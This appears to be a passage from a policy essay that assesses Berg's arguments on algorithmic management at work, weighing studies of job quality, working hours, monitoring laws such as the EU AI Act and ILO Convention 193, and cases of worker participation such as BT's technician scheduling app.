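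The countries also differ in wealth and in how easily an employer can replace someone, and several of the European systems were still pilots. Results also varied within each pair. The researchers had so far found no effect on job quality in the Indian hospitals, and they described their findings on job quality in French and Italian logistics as inconclusive. A later ILO report was less cautious. It described a decline in job quality in India and South Africa and no significant negative effects in France and Italy, according to Rajora (2025) in *Algorithmic management of work led to decline in job quality*.

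The study therefore gives weak support to the claim that institutions matter. It gives even weaker support to Berg's emphasis on social dialogue, because unions had little involvement in decisions about technology in any of the four countries. If something protected the French and Italian workers, it was more likely the law or the general strength of unions there than negotiation over the software.

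### Does generative AI make people work harder?

Generative AI may also raise the pace of work for people who use it, even when no manager tells them to work faster. Xingqi Maggie Ye of UC Berkeley spent eight months observing a 200-person American technology company for a study with Aruna Ranganathan. She told Laura Counts that employees took on tasks that had belonged to others, sent prompts during lunch and in the evening, and worked on several things at once. Many found this exciting at first and felt stretched later. The company is unusual, so the findings may not generalise, and the study had no comparison group.

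*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports a similar pattern in computer records from another company, which had imposed a "2x" mandate on its software developers. After the developers adopted AI, the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%, and they were active on about one more day a month. These figures overstate the change in hours, because a developer who produces more also leaves more timestamps. The mandate may also have lengthened the working day as much as the AI did.

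*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses American time diaries from 2004 to 2023 to compare occupations a quarter and three-quarters of the way up a ranking by exposure to AI. After ChatGPT's release, the working week in the more exposed group grew by 3.75 hours relative to the other group. Chatbot use is an implausible explanation for such a large increase. If the share of people using chatbots were 25 percentage points higher in the more exposed group, each extra user would have had to work 15 more hours a week. Something else probably contributed, and the diaries do not record who used AI.

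Two of their other results are more useful for judging Berg's argument. The extra hours were greater where a few employers dominated local hiring and workers had little bargaining power. After the move to remote work in 2020, hours rose more in occupations more exposed to AI monitoring.

In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in mid-2025 and found that generative AI had cut users' working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. The time people saved had almost no correlation with how much more they produced, and Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly kept the gain as leisure on the job. The figures are the workers' own estimates, and about half of users saved little or no time.

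Workers can keep that hour and a half only as long as their employer does not notice or does not mind. Suh and Oh expect that employers will have to change incentives to turn the saved time into output. Screen monitoring would be one way to do that, and it would leave the Korean workers with much the same AI but less of the benefit. This argument supports Berg's view better than the four-country study does, although nobody has yet tested it directly.

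### The red lines and the law

Berg wants the law to ban some kinds of monitoring outright. Employers could not monitor workers after hours, away from the workplace, or in places where monitoring threatens human dignity, such as bathrooms. They also could not monitor private conversations, especially those with worker representatives. She takes the list from Jeremias Adams-Prassl and colleagues (2023).

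The first ban addresses something that already happens in France, a country with strong labour law. Rani and colleagues report that the tracking systems in logistics workers' vehicles stayed on over a weekend, and that the workers complained to the French data-protection authority after supervisors commented on the Monday about what the workers had done.

Berg's bathroom rule might not cover one South African workplace in the same study, where people had to leave the premises to use the toilet. Biometric records showed when they went on breaks and came back, and the employer did not pay them for the time, but no one was watching them in the bathroom. Speed targets do not cross her red lines either. She leaves risks that vary between industries to collective bargaining, which offers little to workers without a union.

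Three recent laws cover parts of her list.

| | EU platform work directive (2024) | EU AI Act (2024) | ILO Convention 193 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | People who work through digital platforms | Workers and applicants in any industry | Platform workers in countries that ratify it |
| Monitoring outside work | Bans collecting data when a person is neither working nor offering to work | No general ban | No explicit ban |
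| Bathrooms | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Private conversations | Bans processing data about them, including talks with representatives | No general ban | No explicit ban, but data must serve a legitimate purpose |
| Dismissal by software | A human must decide | Human oversight, from December 2027 | Workers can ask for a review, with "appropriate human involvement" |

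The platform directive comes closest to what Berg wants. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. But it protects delivery riders and online freelancers, not warehouse or office workers. Warehouse and office workers have to rely on general data-protection law, which is more open to dispute because it requires monitoring to be "necessary" and "proportionate".

The AI Act covers far more people. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data such as the voice or face, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers some of the call-centre software that Berg and Johnston describe. The Act also classes AI for hiring, evaluating and monitoring workers as high-risk, so suppliers must control risks and check their data, and employers must oversee the system and inform staff. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but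 an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Even then, the Act may not cover simple software, such as the word counter in the Canadian patent, because it does not treat a program as AI if the program only follows rules that people wrote. A law that covers automated systems in general, as the directive and the convention do for platforms, avoids this gap.

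The International Labour Conference adopted Convention 193 on 12 June 2026, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work*, 2026). The convention covers self-employed people as well as employees (Eurofound, *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193*, 2026). Countries still have to ratify it and put it into national law (Garcia, *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy*, 2026).

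Under the convention, platforms must tell workers before they start about automated systems that monitor or evaluate them. Workers can ask for a written explanation of significant decisions that harm them, and for a review if the platform withholds pay or closes their account. In *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, De Stefano (2026) argues that a person must carry out this review and be able to reverse the decision. He also thinks the convention bars platforms from using workers' data to identify union organisers. Both readings are reasonable, but the text is less explicit, and governments may read it differently. De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations and thanks Berg for comments on his paper.

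### The employers' case

Employers have good reasons to want these tools. Managers have favourites, forget things and judge people on first impressions, whereas software can ask every applicant the same questions. It can also match people to work quickly. During the pandemic, Massachusetts used an algorithm to send nursing staff to understaffed care homes, and the number of staff per resident rose. Berg and Johnston observe that the account of this success omits the effect on the nurses. They also describe a scheduling system at the British telecoms company BT that left technicians a choice of jobs.

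Experimental evidence also supports using AI in hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with an AI or a human recruiter. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both groups. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, and 17% more of them were still in the job after a month. The experiment is stronger evidence than the Canadian case, and it suggests that Berg and Johnston go too far in calling optimism about AI in personnel management misplaced. It also fits their test, because the job was fairly standard and the AI gathered information while people made the judgements.

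Berg and Johnston cite a 2023 survey of large firms in which fewer than half had got business value from their investment in personnel technology. The tools have improved since then, but employers are still responsible if a tool discriminates, and they may be unable to explain a decision produced by a supplier's secret code. A faulty program can reject the same kind of applicant at every firm that buys it, so it can affect more people than a biased manager in one department.

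Employers can also argue for lighter rules. Discrimination and data-protection law already apply, small firms cannot afford specialists to check each product, and some tracking protects people, such as a camera that checks whether drivers wear seat belts. The technical standards for complying with the AI Act were late, so employers and suppliers had a fair case for more time. But the delay leaves applicants and staff without the Act's protections for another year. It also doesn't weaken the case for Berg's red lines, since an employer can stop listening to conversations with a union representative without a technical standard.

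## Workers' say over technology: the BT technicians and other cases

Besides red lines, Berg wants "workers in the loop". Her best example is the telecoms company BT, which built its scheduling system with its field technicians. Berg and Johnston report that productivity rose by 10% and mental health absences fell by more than a third.

### How the BT system works

BT has over 20,000 field engineers, who install and repair phone and broadband lines. The system analyses records of past jobs, including their outcomes and the engineers' notes. It then gives each engineer a list of suitable jobs, ordered partly by BT's current priorities, and the engineer picks one on a mobile app. Engineers can plan their own routes, group jobs together and swap them with teammates.

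In *Understanding the implications of artificial intelligence on field service operations* (2022), Wang, Skeete and Owusu studied this system and three other AI projects at BT. They explain that engineers can choose only from non-priority jobs and that the software filters out inefficient choices. Some parts of BT assign only the first job of the day and let engineers choose the rest, while others assign the whole day's work.

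Berg and Johnston write that managers used to oversee the allocation of jobs. But BT began scheduling its workforce with AI in the 1990s, so a computer was probably sending engineers their jobs long before the app existed. The main change was that engineers could now choose their jobs. This makes BT a better example for Berg than her own description suggests, because the gains may be an argument for giving workers a say rather than for replacing managers with software.

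### Where did the gains come from?

Wang and colleagues report a 36% fall in mental health absence, using figures from BT, but do not give a starting level, the number of engineers or a comparison group. If 500 engineers had 25 such absences one year and 16 the next, the 36% fall could easily be luck. A fall from 1,000 to 640 across the whole workforce would be too large to be luck, although a change in sick pay or management might still explain it.

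Wang and colleagues attribute the 10% productivity gain to the list of jobs, but they also give 10% as the result of the whole scheduling project, which included better forecasts of demand and better planning of staff numbers.

One of the three authors headed a BT research unit and worked on the projects, which gave the researchers unusual access but also gave that author an interest in the projects' success. The other two were academics at Cardiff University. All four interviews were with people who had led the projects, so the study has no engineer's account of how the app affected the job.

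Even if the figures are right, the gains could have come from engineers' part in the design, their freedom to choose, or software that wasted less of their time. BT could have learned more by comparing parts of the company that fixed the whole day with those that allowed a choice. It could also have compared engineers who helped with the design with the many who can't have. Wang and colleagues report neither comparison. If both groups of engineers benefited equally, being consulted did not itself make people healthier, although it may have produced a better app.

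Other research shows that workers can benefit from AI, or produce more with it, for reasons unrelated to participation. In surveys described in the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and jobs* (2023), most workers said that AI had improved their health and enjoyment of work. The UCLA Anderson Review reports a field experiment in a Chinese warehouse, where workers thought tasks were assigned more fairly, and worked more productively, when the assignments seemed to come from an algorithm rather than a person. BT has also raised productivity by changing pay, with a 5% increase in an older 13-week trial of performance pay among 5,500 field engineers, described in Personnel Today's *BT's high performers get more home time*.

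Choice is still the most likely cause of any gain in wellbeing. Berg and Johnston cite earlier research in which people who controlled the order and speed of their tasks had better jobs. The evidence that participation in the design helped is weaker, and some of that participation consisted of persuading engineers. Project leaders told Wang and colleagues that engineers needed convincing, partly because they feared for their jobs. The fear was reasonable, because most of BT's AI projects had to promise cost savings, and the leaders admitted that these could displace people.

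### A hiring tool and a nursing scheme

Berg and Johnston's other successful case is a large multinational that spent two years building a hiring tool. In the first pilot, the program's choice of promising candidates differed from that of the company's managers. The developers asked the managers to write down why they had chosen or rejected people, and retrained the program on their reasons. The retrained program still fell short, so the company settled on a hybrid of machine learning and human expertise. It also replaced neural networks, whose calculations are very hard to follow, with simpler linear methods. A linear method adds up points, perhaps three for a test result and two for relevant experience, so a manager can see why one candidate scored higher than another.

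This case supports involving the people who use a tool, but the applicants assessed with it had no say. Training a program on managers' reasons may also reproduce their prejudices, though these are easier to spot in a points system. Berg and Johnston do not report whether the company later made better hires.

The Massachusetts nursing scheme is a harder case for Berg. Care homes requested staff through an online portal. *Matching medical staff to long term care facilities to respond to COVID-19* (Zarei, Ghanbarpour Mamaghani and colleagues, 2023) describes the mathematical model that matched these requests with the few people available. According to Berg and Johnston, the algorithm used the urgency of each home's need and its location, and each worker's qualifications, location and availability. The scheme raised both staffing levels and the hours worked per day. The people behind the project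 credited close collaboration between the care homes, policymakers and their own team.

Some nurses may have welcomed the extra pay from longer hours while others may have been exhausted, but the published account leaves the nurses out. The scheme still met its staffing goals, apparently without nurses' help in designing it, so a system can do what its owners want without workers' participation. The better argument for participation is that workers care about things the owners may forget to measure.

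### Why Berg wants workers involved

Berg and Johnston say that personnel managers should help design any AI system they use, and that workers should join them when the system schedules or rates people. They expect this to improve all three parts of their test: the objective, the data and the programming.

Workers know about tasks that leave no digital trace. Berg and Johnston point to "work-to-rule" protests, in which staff do only what their job descriptions require. These protests are disruptive because much necessary work is not in anyone's job description. Workers also know what tends to go wrong. In one slaughterhouse, a monitoring system classed people's movements as productive or unproductive but made no allowance for unexpected problems on the line, so someone waiting for a stalled line to restart could have looked idle.

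Berg and Johnston add that people trust and accept tools they have helped to shape. This is a weaker reason to give workers a say, since workers can accept a bad tool, and their acceptance may matter more to the employer than to them.

Berg calls job security fundamental to participation. An engineer who knows how to do a two-hour repair in one hour can share the method if his job is safe, and perhaps finish early. If the company is looking for jobs to cut, he would be foolish to mention it, and the designers will never learn about it. In their ILO working paper *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (2025), Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues likewise observe that workers who don't fear losing their jobs are more willing to cooperate on productivity.

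One case is AEON, a Japanese retail group whose managers and unions assess AI projects in a joint committee. When self-checkouts reduced the need for cashiers, AEON moved staff to picking online orders, preparing food and helping customers. Japan is short of workers, however, so AEON had good reason to keep its staff. Keeping them would cost far more at a company with too many people.

### What each channel can settle

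Workers can influence technology through works councils, collective agreements or informal teamwork. A works council is a group of representatives elected by a workplace's employees. In Germany, an employer that wants to introduce technology capable of monitoring performance or behaviour needs the council's agreement or, if the two cannot agree, a ruling from a conciliation board. The council cannot call a strike and mostly leaves pay to unions.

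Deutsche Telekom's works council has used these powers extensively. Managers can collect performance data only for groups of at least five employees. Individuals can see their own results, but team leaders may not ask for them. The company may not use software to analyse employees' emotions, and a joint committee assesses the risks of new systems before the company buys them. Works councillors told Doellgast and colleagues that the agreements had improved health and safety and made staff more positive about the AI the company adopted. The councillors had helped negotiate the agreements, so they were not neutral, but the rules are specific enough to enforce.

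A collective agreement is a contract between a union and one or more employers. It can cover pay and job guarantees as well as software, and the union can often threaten to strike to get one. In 2018 the Culinary Union in Las Vegas negotiated agreements with 34 casino resorts that let it bargain over new technology while a contract was running. One employer then gave its housekeepers an app that set the order in which they cleaned rooms. They had previously chosen the order themselves.

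The union requested the app's data, and a member's son wrote a program to search it. Within a couple of months he had found hundreds of cases where a housekeeper had cleaned more rooms than the contract allowed. Housekeepers also kept paper records of where the app sent them and used them to map its zigzag routes. They showed the maps to the app's developers during bargaining, and the employer agreed to restore their discretion. In one respect this is better evidence for worker participation than the BT case, because Doellgast and colleagues explain how the workers found the fault and why the employer had to listen.

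Informal teamwork doesn't require a union or a law. Designers who ride along with an engineer can learn in a day that their travel time estimates are wrong. But if a manager later removes the engineers' choice of jobs, they have nothing to enforce under an informal arrangement. BT's project leaders said they also had to involve the union at the trial stage if a system would change where engineers worked or what they did.

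### Does consultation make workers more open to technology?

Berg's claim that workers are most open to technology in the Nordic countries, followed by Germany, has some support. In a 2017 European Commission survey, about 80% of Swedes had a positive view of robots and AI, compared with 61% of people across the EU. But this does not show that consultation caused the Swedes' positive view.

Comparisons between workplaces give mixed results. Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini examined more than 20,000 European workplaces and found that those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots and software for analysing data. In Germany, Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes found in 2019 that workplaces with works councils generally had less digital technology than similar ones without. But where many jobs were physically demanding, workplaces with councils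 had more. Perhaps councils welcome machines that reduce physical strain and are warier of software used to monitor workers. That would be sensible, but more selective than the general openness Berg describes.

A change in Finnish law provides stronger evidence about cause and effect. In 1991, workers in firms with at least 150 employees gained a right to representation in company management, usually on the board. Jarkko Harju, Simon Jäger and Benjamin Schoefer compared firms above and below this threshold before and after the change. Productivity and investment in equipment rose slightly, while job quality improved a little at most. An extension of workplace representation in 2008 had similarly small effects.

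These findings are reassuring for employers who fear that consultation will stop them from investing. They are less encouraging for Berg, because workers gained little. Finnish unions were already strong, so the new rights may have added less than they would elsewhere, and the study is not about AI. Still, it gives reason to doubt that giving workers a say will by itself cut absence by a third.

### Who gets a say, and does it count?

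Success stories may be poor evidence if researchers mainly hear about successes. Doellgast and colleagues found many of their cases at conferences on social dialogue and through contacts, and much of their information comes from union representatives. Broader surveys partly reduce this problem. Marguerita Lane and colleagues at the OECD surveyed about 5,300 workers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries, and those whose employers consulted them about technology reported better results from AI. But employers who consult workers may also be better employers in other ways, so consultation may not be the cause.

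Participation also takes time. Two years was a long time to spend on a hiring tool in the 2010s, and AI models now change so fast that such a tool might be obsolete before it was ready. Berg and Johnston accept the delay as worthwhile. A better answer is to agree on rules before choosing products, so that the parties do not have to start again with every new model. IBM's German works council did this in 2020 with an agreement that sorts uses of AI by risk. The agreement bans automated personnel decisions without human oversight, allows training recommendations that only the employee and supervisor can see, and requires further scrutiny for uses in between, such as career planning.

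The objection that few workers have anyone to speak for them is much harder to answer. *Social dialogue and AI*, an account of an ILO and OECD focus group to which Berg contributed in 2024, mentions a union database of agreements on AI and algorithmic management that contained only 23. More than half of the world's workers are in informal employment, and many of them work for themselves. A street trader who loses customers to an online shop has no employer to consult. Berg's other proposals, especially tax-funded social protection, would do more for the trader than having workers in the loop could.

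Workers employed by contractors have a related problem, because the company that buys the technology is not their employer. In South Korea, KB Bank planned to end its contracts with two call-centre firms after chatbots reduced customer calls, and 240 people would have lost their jobs. Their union protested outside the bank and won support from politicians and the union of the bank's own staff, and the bank backed down. The workers succeeded through public pressure, without any formal right to consultation.

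Managers can also consult workers only as a source of information and still make the decisions themselves. For example, according to CXM's *BT Group slashes carbon footprint and boosts productivity*, BT gave its field engineers an anonymous survey before reorganising their work. It learned that engineers sometimes arrived to find the customer out, and that some took two hours over jobs that others did much faster. Managers then "quietly reduced" the time allowed for certain tasks.

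Workers also need to know when a system changes after its introduction. Another BT program decides whether a disused phone line needs an engineer's visit before a customer can use it again. A senior developer told Wang and colleagues that someone responsible for revenue could adjust a setting so that BT sent out more engineers and earned more, while the engineers' managers would not know why there was more work.

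German works councils can bring in an outside expert on AI, which should help them notice such changes. Even so, Doellgast and colleagues describe a German logistics company whose works council had little involvement once new software was running, because managers knew so much more about it. But the council had already secured an agreement that the company would not use the software to cut jobs or raise performance targets. This binding agreement was probably worth more to the workers than a place on the design team.
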